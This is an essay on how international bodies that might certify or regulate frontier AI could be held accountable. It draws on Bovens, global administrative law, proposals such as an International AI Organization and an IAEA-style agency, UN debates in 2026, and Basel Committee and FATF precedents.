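# Accountability of International Bodies That Certify or Regulate Frontier AI

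## What accountability means for an international certifying body

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A small number of companies develop these models, and the effects cross borders, so some researchers have proposed an international body to certify or regulate them. No body does so at present, so evidence about how one would answer for its decisions has to come from older bodies in other fields. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers, agrees on how much capital banks should hold. The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets food standards that carry weight under world trade law. The Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' measures against money laundering. All three influence people who cannot easily see the evidence behind their decisions, take part in making those decisions or appeal against them. A body's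 accountability gap is the difference between its practical influence and the procedural controls on it.

### An invented case

Suppose a laboratory in country A has trained a frontier model and wants to sell it in country B. B's law forbids the sale of any frontier model without a certificate from an international body, which A, B and some other states founded by treaty. The body's assessors test the model, keep some of their methods and results secret, and recommend whether to certify it. The body then decides. Country C never joined the body. The laboratory does not sell the model in C, but criminals who buy access in B could use it to break into hospital computers in C, which would harm patients.

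The body can make two kinds of error, which harm different people. If it refuses to certify a safe model, the laboratory loses a market and customers in B lose a product. If it certifies a dangerous one, patients in C are harmed. The laboratory will hear of a refusal at once, knows the model better than the assessors do, and can afford lawyers, whereas the patients may never learn that the body made a decision.

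### Information, justification and consequences

People use "accountability" for almost any quality they like in government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, needed a narrower definition to test whether the European Union had the accountability deficits its critics alleged. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

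In the invented case, the actor is the certifying body, and the forum might be an assembly of its member states, a court, an audit office or a professional association. The body tells the forum which tests it ran on the model and defends its view that the results were good enough, and the forum questions that defence. The forum must then be able to act on a bad answer, for example by sending the certificate back for a new decision, cutting the budget or dismissing the director. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, but not that they be used or that the forum impose them itself. An ombudsman who cannot give orders still counts if a parliament backs the ombudsman's report and can put pressure on the body.

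This definition rules out several things that often pass for accountability, including transparency. If the body published every test result but nobody had the standing to demand an explanation, it would be transparent and unaccountable. A body can also be accountable without being transparent, which may matter more for frontier AI. A committee with security clearance could question the assessors in private and overturn their decision, which would satisfy the definition even though the public saw nothing. Bovens treats open information as a precondition that helps a forum do its work.

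Participation happens before a decision, as when a laboratory or a charity comments on a draft standard, whereas the body gives an account afterwards. Control is broader than accountability because A and B could steer the body through its treaty, budget or instructions without its ever having to justify anything. Legitimacy concerns whether people accept the body's authority as rightful. Bovens regards it as an indirect benefit that giving accounts may bring. A body can have legitimacy for years because of its technical reputation without being accountable to anyone, though that acceptance may not survive a serious mistake.

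### What the body would have to answer for

The answer depends on what the body does, and "regulating AI" covers at least five different jobs.

Standard-setting means writing general requirements, such as a rule that a model must give no usable help to someone attacking a hospital network. The hard part is deciding how much help is too much. Those who write the standard owe an explanation of why they chose that limit and whom they consulted, but they have not yet judged any particular company.

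Evaluators test what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold, but they do not permit or forbid anything. They are accountable for the quality of their findings, which means whether the test measured the right thing and whether another competent team would have got the same result.

Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent to evaluate or certify. It attracts little attention because it does not involve examining models directly, but whoever grants it decides whose findings count. If all the accredited assessors depended on AI laboratories for their income, a complaint about one certificate would not address that dependence.

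Certification is a formal statement that a model, a company or a country meets set requirements. A body that certified countries would judge each country's regulation of AI and leave it to the country to judge individual models. The claim to a hearing, to reasons and to an appeal is strongest in certification because the decision falls on a named party.

Regulating, in the strict sense, means making and enforcing binding rules. In the invented case, B regulates and the international body does not, because B's law stops the sale. This arrangement gives everybody an excuse. B's ministry can tell an angry laboratory that it merely follows the certificate. The body can say that it only gave a technical opinion, which B chose to make compulsory. Any outside assessors can say that they only ran the tests. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision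 that a forum cannot tell whom to question. Splitting certification between an international body and national regulators would build in that problem, so the treaty would have to settle in advance who answers for which step.

### Global administrative law

Administrative law is the part of domestic law that governs how officials reach decisions. It typically gives people a right to present their case and to have an independent tribunal review the decision. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) proposed that something similar was developing among international bodies. They began from what they called an accountability deficit. Governments cannot deal with banking crises, pollution or refugee movements on their own, so they set up treaties and networks of officials. Committees and secretariats then fill in the detail, but they are not directly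 subject to national governments or courts, or even, where there is a treaty, to the states that signed it.

The traditional answer to this worry is that international bodies answer to states, and states answer to their voters and judges. Kingsbury and colleagues think this answer is no longer credible. Global standards constrain the national officials who are supposed to be in charge, and some global bodies have too much discretion to count as mere agents of the states that created them. The traditional answer also has a simpler problem in the invented case, because the chain from body to state to voter never reaches C.

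They define global administrative law as the mechanisms, principles, practices and supporting social understandings that affect the accountability of global administrative bodies. Its procedural demands are transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review. The word "law" needs some caution, because they doubted that anyone could yet write down a definite body of rules. Treaties rarely deal with these matters, and custom still comes mainly from the conduct of states. Kingsbury (2020), in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, calls the original project explicitly a normative intervention and says its practices have been adopted unevenly and often voluntarily. The laboratory in A could not plead global administrative law in court as it would a statute. It would have to find the right to a hearing in the body's own treaty or rules, or in the law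 of B.

Where it could find one depends on the kind of body it faces. Kingsbury and colleagues distinguish five types of global administration, which overlap in practice. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical. The AI security institutes in the second row are government bodies that evaluate frontier models.

| Type of administration | Example from Kingsbury and colleagues | A frontier AI equivalent |
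|---|---|---|
| Formal international organisation | UN Security Council and its sanctions committees | A treaty body with its own assessors |
| Network of national regulators | Basel Committee | AI security institutes that agree on common tests |
| National regulators acting under an international regime ("distributed" administration) | National agencies that carry out environmental treaties | B's regulator, certifying foreign models under agreed rules |
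| Hybrid of governments and private parties | Codex Alimentarius Commission | A board on which governments and laboratories both vote |
| Private body with regulatory functions | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | An industry consortium whose certificates B accepts |

If B's own regulator issues the certificate, B's courts are an obvious place to complain, but they are much less useful against a treaty organisation. Hybrid bodies, which have both government and private members, are a particular concern because public law constrains the government members while the private members may owe conflicting duties such as commercial confidentiality. A certifier with laboratories on its board would have that conflict from the start.

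In 2005, international bodies met the procedural demands unevenly. The Financial Action Task Force let even non-member states comment before it put them on its list of non-cooperating countries. The Basel Committee posted drafts, invited comments and gave reasons for its revisions, but most rule-making bodies gave no reasons. People affected by World Bank projects could complain to the bank's Inspection Panel, which could report and make recommendations but could not stop a project.

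The nearest precedent for the invented case is a dispute over shrimp imports. The United States restricted imports from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles in the way it required. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the exporting states had had no formal opportunity to be heard or to answer the arguments against them. Kingsbury and colleagues take the ruling as a striking sign that a country must give some form of due process to the foreigners it shuts out of its market. B is in the position of the United States and A in that of the exporters, so the laboratory's government has a decent argument for a hearing, for reasons and for review, but nobody in the shrimp case was in C's position.

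### Answering to those who delegate and to those whom the decision affects

That omission reflects a disagreement about what accountability is for. One purpose is to keep a body within its founders' mandate. A, B and the other member states delegated powers to the body, so they may ask whether it ran the required tests and spent their money properly. On this view, C has no standing to ask because it delegated no powers. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who compiled a well-known list of accountability mechanisms in world politics, make a similar distinction between people who entrust power and people who are affected by it.

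Another purpose of accountability is to protect the rights of those a decision affects. The argument is that if an authority damages someone's interests, it should not matter whether that authority is national or international. Kingsbury and colleagues observe that such rights ordinarily belong to the direct subjects of regulation, here the laboratory and perhaps its government, but they allow that people affected less directly might have rights too. Richard Stewart, one of the three, later wrote about the neglect of such outsiders, which he called "disregard". An even more ambitious aim would be to make global administration democratic. Kingsbury and colleagues doubt that anyone has a convincing theory of how to do this, or even of who the relevant public would be. They suggest that it may be better for now to set the question aside and work on controlling abuses of power.

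Serving the founders well can make things worse for everyone else. A's government would like its laboratory to earn money abroad, and B's would like its firms to have the newest model, so both might press the body for quick and lenient certificates. If the body complied, it would be fully accountable to them while passing the risk to C. *Guarding the guards* (Hirschmann 2018) examines human rights violations by international organisations, where traditional forms of accountability have often failed, and describes a "pluralist" form in which third parties hold the organisations to account. A hospital association in C might try to do this, but by Bovens's test it would succeed only if the body felt obliged to reply and stood to lose something by replying badly.

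### Objections

Harlow (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, doubts that there is a common set of principles to apply. She looked for one in four places: the procedural rules of national administrative law, the rule-of-law values promoted by free-traders, the "good governance" values of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and human rights. She concluded that a universal set is difficult to identify and not especially desirable, since administrative law is mainly a Western construct that protects Western interests and may hurt developing economies. She also objects to tribunals turning political questions into legal ones. That objection applies fairly well to AI. How much risk of an attack on hospitals to tolerate in exchange for a useful product is a political question, and judges reviewing a certificate could end up deciding it as if it were a question of procedure.

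Kingsbury and colleagues concede that their models are European and American. They argue, however, that one need not be a liberal to want an organisation kept within its mandate or the rights of states protected, and that different societies might support similar institutions for different reasons. This seems right as a defence of minimal accountability, since a government of almost any kind would want a hearing before its laboratory lost a foreign market. But minimal accountability does little for patients in C, whose own government may not take up their case, and Kingsbury and colleagues accept that anything more demanding probably has to rest on individual rights or democracy. Harlow prefers diversity and pluralism. These are easier to arrange when each country makes its own decision about an AI model than when one certificate opens many markets, because someone has to choose the single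 procedure behind that certificate.

Chimni (2005) makes a more damaging objection in *Co-option and Resistance*. He argues that procedure cannot be separated from the substance of the rules, and that adding fair procedure to unjust rules may only make the injustice look respectable. He applies this to the shrimp case, where the ruling obliged the United States to consult and negotiate but not to reach agreement, so an exporting country still could not prevent the restriction. He quotes Greg Shaffer, a trade law scholar, who reports that the State Department then revised its procedures but still required foreign shrimpers to fit the American device for keeping turtles out of nets. Chimni adds that transnational corporations, with their huge resources, are better placed than others to use administrative law for their own ends.

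Later evidence partly supports him. Kingsbury, who is on the other side of the argument, reports that pharmaceutical companies pushed successfully for extensive administrative procedures in the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property and again in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, to strengthen protection for their products and constrain governments. He also notes that European campaigners who had once favoured transparency and participation later criticised such provisions in trade agreements as a licence for business to lobby. Laboratories would probably behave as the pharmaceutical companies did, since rights to a hearing, reasons and an appeal are most useful to a party that knows about the decision and has a legal department.

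In defending their approach in 2005, Kingsbury and colleagues called the charge of imperial institutions "certainly plausible". They admitted that most current proposals would increase accountability towards Northern populations, firms and states, and that bringing the developing world into the decisions might be more urgent. But they argued that describing these bodies as administrators exposes their power and gives critics something definite to attack. Kingsbury later wrote that whether the procedures turn out to be only for show depends partly on struggles fought case by case. Chimni also thinks that procedure can help weaker parties under certain conditions, including money and technical assistance so that poor states and relevant organisations can really take part, laws that give access to information, and social movements that keep watch. In the invented case, a right for C to comment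 on a certificate would be worth very little unless somebody also paid for people in C who could read an evaluation report.

Rached is troubled by the vagueness of "accountability". In *Doomed aspiration of pure instrumentality* (2014), she maps the different meanings that legal theorists have given the word and, as the title suggests, doubts that global administrative law can use it as a neutral tool. Her *The Concept(s) of Accountability* (2016) contrasts accountability with first-order ideals such as democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The political scientist Lindberg counted well over 100 subtypes and usages in the literature. He also objects to talk of actors and forums, which he regards as reinventing the wheel.

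Bovens's narrow definition lets an observer establish, fairly mechanically, whether the certifying body owes an account to anyone, and for what. It does not settle who ought to receive the account or by what standard they should judge it. Bovens offers three standards: whether elected bodies can control the actor, whether the arrangement curbs abuse of power, and whether it makes the actor learn from its mistakes. The same arrangement can do well on one and badly on another. Rached is therefore right that "the body should be more accountable" becomes a proposal only when somebody names the forum, the question and the penalty.

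More procedure is not always better. Kingsbury accepts that it takes money and time, and that formal participation, reason-giving and review may be unnecessary or even harmful where technical standards help firms to coordinate and outsiders are little affected. He sees far more need for them where a programme has large distributional consequences or may impose serious deprivations on people. A common file format for reporting test results would need very little procedure, while a certificate that exposes hospitals in a non-member country to attack would need a good deal.

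## Existing and proposed international bodies for frontier AI

How much procedure a body needs depends on what it can do to people, and the international AI bodies that existed at the end of 2026 could do very little. Their members collected evidence, held meetings and compared testing methods, but none of these bodies could refuse the laboratory in country A a certificate. Researchers have designed several bodies that could, mostly by borrowing from aviation, nuclear energy and anti-money-laundering regulation. Governments spent much of 2026 arguing about whether such a body should exist.

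### What exists

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the UN meeting summary *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, both should promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides. The Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). They serve for three years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies.

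Guterres wants the Panel to give every state an independent scientific view, whatever its technical capacity. The Panel could tell B's ministry that models of a certain kind help people attack hospital networks, but it cannot forbid such a model or order a laboratory to submit one for testing. Its influence would be indirect. If B's regulator adopted one of its findings as a threshold, the Panel's 40 scientists would have helped decide which products reached B, and the laboratory would find it hard to appeal against a scientific assessment. The Global Dialogue is a forum where governments discuss AI policy, and it cannot bind them.

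Another group is the network of AI security institutes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore among its founders. Common testing methods are useful because two teams that test the same model differently may reach opposite conclusions. But any legal power belongs to the member governments, so if Britain's institute found that a model helped attackers, the network could not stop Singapore from allowing the model's sale.

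China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026. It does not certify frontier models, and so far it seems to matter mainly as a diplomatic forum outside the UN where states can cooperate on AI under Chinese leadership.

### Jurisdictional certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed proposal for an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose oversight of AI meets an agreed minimum. The proposed body is modelled on the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force. It would cover only civilian AI, defined as all AI except systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence.

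In the invented case, the scheme would work roughly as follows. The member states agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI. The organisation examines A's oversight and certifies A. A's regulator applies the standards to the laboratory and its model, and B admits the model because A is certified. If A fails, B's law bans any import from A whose supply chain includes AI, so the laboratory loses B's market however careful it has been. Members can also stop exporting specialised chips to A.

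Trager and colleagues suggest that members might have to write these bans into their own laws to keep their certificates. States normally prefer to leave the enforcement of international rules to others. Here, a state that kept trading with A would risk its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcement only by acting together. The mechanism is clever, but it worsens the accountability problem. If B's government thought the organisation had treated A unfairly, it could not disregard the decision without risking B's certificate. This weakens national override, which is a crude check on international mistakes but may be the only quick one.

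Trager and colleagues argue that leaving companies to national regulators would ease the fear that other states might use an international monitor to get hold of a laboratory's technology, and that national regulators could respond quickly to violations. A laboratory could also challenge a refusal by its national regulator in that country's courts, under ordinary administrative law. The international assessors could rely largely on statutes, budgets and inspection records, which are easier to publish than the results of a test of a model's hacking skills.

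The laboratory is worse off if the organisation rejects A. The decision is against a country, so A's government would presumably have to contest it and might have reasons not to. Jurisdictional certification also changes C's position, because a country that stays out loses exports and perhaps access to chips, while its patients still depend on a regulator in A that they cannot vote out.

Trager and colleagues reply that developing countries could join cheaply, because the organisation could monitor firms for any state that wanted it to. This would help C, but the organisation would then certify oversight that its own staff had partly carried out, which would give it a reason not to find fault.

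The proposal is fairly specific about participation. The board should include states with frontier laboratories, states without them, technical experts and civil society, and its procedures should guard against anyone using the organisation for political ends outside its mandate. A core group would manage the founding and settle the structure within six months of a summit, with input from all UN members, charities, unions and consumer groups. Six months is very little time to consult so many people, and the proposal acknowledges that a smaller set of states may have to begin alone. Its opening list of recommendations does not include a duty to publish assessments or a way for a country that fails one to appeal.

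The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, came close to a trial of the certifying step. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked on the jurisdictional proposal, and Zeng Yi, of Beijing's AI safety institute, led the study. Their team used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, on 22 indicators. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A certifier that required incident reporting would therefore have failed at least 17 of the 24, and access to a market that excludes most countries is a weak incentive to join a certification scheme. The team insisted that its results were neither a judgement nor a ranking of any country, a position that would be harder to maintain if trade depended on the results.

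### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists functions that might need to be performed internationally and groups them into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus, an Advanced AI Governance Organization would be responsible for rules, a Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would do research. The UN has since created a Scientific Panel that resembles the Commission, but the Governance Organization has no counterpart yet.

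Its core work would be to set international standards for advanced models and help people to apply them. It might also monitor compliance, either independently or with industry groups. Ho and colleagues define monitoring as conducting audits and evaluations and issuing certificates or licences. Whether the organisation took on this role matters a great deal, because if it licensed models it would decide the laboratory's case itself, whereas if it only wrote standards, B would decide what to do with them.

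They also leave open whether governments alone would run the organisation or share control with companies and others. If companies shared control, the organisation would have the conflict of duties that Kingsbury and colleagues identified in hybrid bodies. Companies have already influenced the designs. Several of the researchers behind this design worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and two behind jurisdictional certification worked for Microsoft.

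The case for the organisation rests on people in C's position. Ho and colleagues argue that national regulation may fail to control the risks even inside a country that regulates well, because users can reach models from other countries and accidents and misuse have effects across borders. Competition makes this worse, because governments that want to lead in AI have a reason to regulate lightly. Those governments also have a reason to stay out of the organisation, and Ho and colleagues treat participation as an unsolved problem, along with standards that cannot keep pace with the technology. They expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult. Trager worked on both this paper and the one proposing the jurisdictional scheme, which addresses participation through trade sanctions.

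### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Belfield proposes a version for AI that would inspect computing power. He assumes that better models will keep needing more of it, so a company training a frontier model must have an enormous data centre full of scarce chips. In 2024 he thought international governance could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas the nuclear goods under comparable export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

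National rules would come first. A company would notify its government before a training run above a computation threshold, then usually put at 10²⁶ operations. Later it might have to submit a risk assessment or get permission. Auditors of data centres could look for secret training by sending cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run, but the check would not reveal what it was computing. Independent evaluators would test the model, and the regulator could eventually block its release.

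An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Belfield thinks it could grow out of the network of AI security institutes, starting with joint evaluations and moving on to trial inspections of data centres. Its mandate, like the IAEA's, would be to spread the benefits of the technology and to check that countries observe the safeguards. A Secure Chips Agreement, which he models on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would prevent countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their domestic regulation.

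Belfield's proposal is also jurisdictional certification, but the sanction is a chip ban instead of an import ban. An import ban hurts any country that exports goods with AI somewhere in the supply chain, whereas a chip ban mainly hurts countries that want to train models or run them on a large scale. A chip ban would also give much of the practical power to the states that control chip exports. Belfield would build on existing export controls, which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have already used against China. Unless the agreement obliged those states to sell to every certified country, China could pass the agency's assessment and still receive no chips. An appeal within the agency would not help, because China's complaint would be against the exporters.

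Computing power is also imperfect evidence of danger. Usage reports can show that somebody trained a large model, but not whether the model would help to attack a hospital, so the scheme needs evaluations too. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Smaller developers could therefore reach a dangerous capability, yet Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only a few systems. He concedes that his scenarios would be much less attractive if algorithms improved enough, or if companies learned to spread training across many sites. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the American executive order containing the 10²⁶ threshold, which was one of the scheme's national foundations.

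The nuclear comparison may also put off the countries that would have to join. Renata Dwan worked on the team that negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN commitments on digital technology. She said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that developing countries had asked whether talk of safety was a way to deny them access, and had worried about another non-proliferation treaty. Dwan now sees more agreement that states need to discuss safety, but a treaty that withheld chips from uncertified countries would closely resemble the one developing countries feared.

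| Body | What it decides | Main evidence | Whom its decisions bind | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | Scientific assessments | Research on AI | Nobody | 40 experts whom the General Assembly approved |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nothing binding | Discussion among governments | Nobody | UN member states and others |
| Network of AI security institutes | Common approaches to testing | Members' evaluations | Nobody, unless a government adopts them | Member institutes |
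| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | Whether a country's oversight is good enough | National regulation, and firm-level monitoring where a state asks for it | Member states, with trade sanctions on uncertified ones | A board of states, experts and civil society |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Standards, and possibly certificates or licences | Audits and evaluations, if it monitors | Depends on the later regime | Governments, perhaps with companies and others |
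| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Whether a country's frontier regulation complies | Evaluations, compliance monitoring and data-centre audits | States that need advanced chips | Allied institutes at first |

### The Call for Control

Political demands for such a body grew, but none of the proposed designs was implemented. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff at the leading laboratories, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, as MLex reported in *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). OpenAI later called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo.

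On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

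Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text describes a weaker body than that comparison suggests. Enabling verification could mean anything from running inspections to publishing a manual, and convening states means holding meetings. The leaders did not ask for a body that could certify a model or keep one off the market. Nor did they specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, whether the public would see the evidence, or how a laboratory or a country could dispute the finding. They did want countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, which would help C understand a decision even if C had no say in it.

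The two-page statement binds nobody. It does not need an appeals procedure, and its signatories could not have imposed one. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first to sign, according to the Hindustan Times's *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres welcomed the initiative. The next day he asked the General Assembly to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight, according to People's Daily Online's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

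### The American objection and the Chinese position

The United States had already opposed the Scientific Panel, which was approved by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. Shorouk News gives the fullest account of the American reasons in *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. Lauren Lovelace, of the American mission, argued that the Panel went far beyond the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. She said her government would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the Panel's members had not been selected transparently.

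That last point is a demand for accountability, which the UN has only partly answered. There were 2,600 candidates, so there was competition, but that doesn't tell us why these 40 people were chosen. The argument about authority is weak against the panel, which has no authority. It would be much stronger against Trager's proposed organisation, where governments hostile to the United States could help decide whether American laboratories sold their models abroad.

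On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, telling the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His objection does not cover every agreement, since the Center also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Such a deal leaves each government in charge of its own laboratories and excludes other countries.

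China argued at the same meeting for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help certain major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) on the Russian site CNews. This continued an older policy. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries get access to AI, with the support of 140 states, according to *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) in Vedomosti. In October 2026 China published its "Xiong'an Vision", in which it favours rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries.

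China has a fair point about representation. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states had no representation in seven major initiatives on AI governance. But China also has an interest in the forum it recommends, because it can expect more support in the General Assembly than among the states that control advanced chips. And a government that supports UN rules may still refuse to let foreign assessors test its own companies' models.

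### The vote of November 2026

The autumn's diplomacy also included a letter from scientists on 13 October, a summit in Bridgetown and the Paris Call for AI Security in November, but it did not produce a certifying body. In late November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports 42.

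The Russian draft resolution concerned the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It affirmed a central role for the UN in discussing AI and excluded military uses. It also opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, and called for wider access for developing countries. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full General Assembly was due to consider it in December.

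The vote is a poor measure of how many states want international regulation. Norway, which had launched the Call for Control two months earlier, voted against. The leaders of Canada and Australia had signed the Call, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Ireland complained on behalf of the European Union that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. The American delegation said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

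Some other delegations were more concerned with who could take part. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role in making the rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate properly in the second Global Dialogue. Countries that cannot afford to attend such discussions are also unlikely to be able to contest a certificate.

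Certification enforced through market access works only if enough large markets accept the same certificate. In this vote, China, India and Brazil were on one side and the United States, the European Union and Japan were on the other, even though the text gave no one the power to refuse a model. If each side eventually founded its own certifier, a laboratory that failed one side's assessment could still sell its model in the other side's markets.

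## How non-binding decisions gain force, and how far states control them

A certification decision restricts market access only when someone acts on it, usually someone other than the body that issued it. Banks in most of the world measure their capital by the Basel Committee's formulas, and governments rewrite their laws to stay off the lists of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), although neither body can give orders to a bank or a parliament.

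Non-binding decisions gain force in several ways, which often reinforce one another. Regulators copy the international body's rules into national law. Governments with large markets admit only those who comply. A treaty made for another purpose may oblige its members to use the rules. Private firms with no legal duty to act on the body's decisions may use them as a convenient measure of risk.

### The Basel Committee

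The Basel Committee began its work after the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, causing confusion over who should settle its liabilities. A year later the committee issued a "concordat" that divided the supervision of international banks between their home and host countries. According to *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision*, the committee chose that word to show that the agreement did not have the force of a treaty.

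The Basel Committee has stayed informal. Its charter gives it no supranational authority and its decisions no legal force, so it relies on its members' commitments. Those members are central banks and banking supervisors, so when "a state" agrees to a Basel rule, a technical agency has agreed and the parliament may not have discussed it. The committee also lacks legal personality (*Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*), which makes it awkward to sue.

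The Basel Committee's rules are not binding, but they have spread widely. In 1988 the committee asked banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. According to the committee's own history, virtually all countries with internationally active banks eventually introduced the framework. The committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by Poland's financial supervisor, KNF. Poland has no seat, but its banks follow Basel rules because the European Union puts them into EU law.

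Countries outside the Basel Committee have practical reasons to adopt its rules. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use the committee's principles when they assess a country's banking supervision. A foreign regulator deciding whether to admit a country's banks wants to know that someone competent supervises them at home. Lenders can compare banks more easily when the banks calculate their capital the same way. As more countries adopt the rules, a country that uses different ones faces more pressure to justify them.

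Large members can still decline to follow the rules. In 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's version of its bank capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, partly because the EU had exempted some derivatives from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption. A small country whose banks depend on foreign credit would run a greater risk by doing the same.

Frontier AI standards could spread in much the same way. If B's ministry has few people who can design a test for hacking skills, copying an international test saves it a lot of work. B's parliament then votes on a text that specialists negotiated elsewhere. It can amend the text, but laboratories will point out that every amendment gives them a separate rule to follow in B.

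### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 governments set up FATF in 1989. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes it as a body of 65 people in Paris. FATF has issued 40 recommendations on how states should fight money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. FATF and nine regional bodies evaluate whether countries, including many that are not FATF members, follow these recommendations.

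*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, describes the procedure. A team of about five experts from volunteer countries studies the country's laws and visits for roughly ten working days. The team then drafts a report, which FATF members discuss at a plenary meeting at least 27 weeks after the visit. The country can comment on the draft and meet the team to settle disagreements, but the plenary decides the final wording.

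A country that does badly normally has a year to correct the worst faults. If it fails, FATF works out an action plan with it. Once the country's leaders commit to the plan, FATF puts the country on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. A country that refuses to commit, or makes too little progress, can go on the blacklist. Côte d'Ivoire joined the grey list in October 2024. FATF found in June 2026 that it had substantially completed its plan, checked this with a visit, and removed it on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). The procedure is fairly generous, since it gives the country a hearing, a warning and time to improve.

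Neither list binds a bank directly. For blacklisted countries, FATF asks governments to require extra checks and, for Iran and North Korea, countermeasures. National authorities pass the lists on, as India's central bank did after the February 2026 meeting, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains to American banks that their legal duty comes from national law, and that grey-listing a country does not in itself require extra checks on every customer connected with it.

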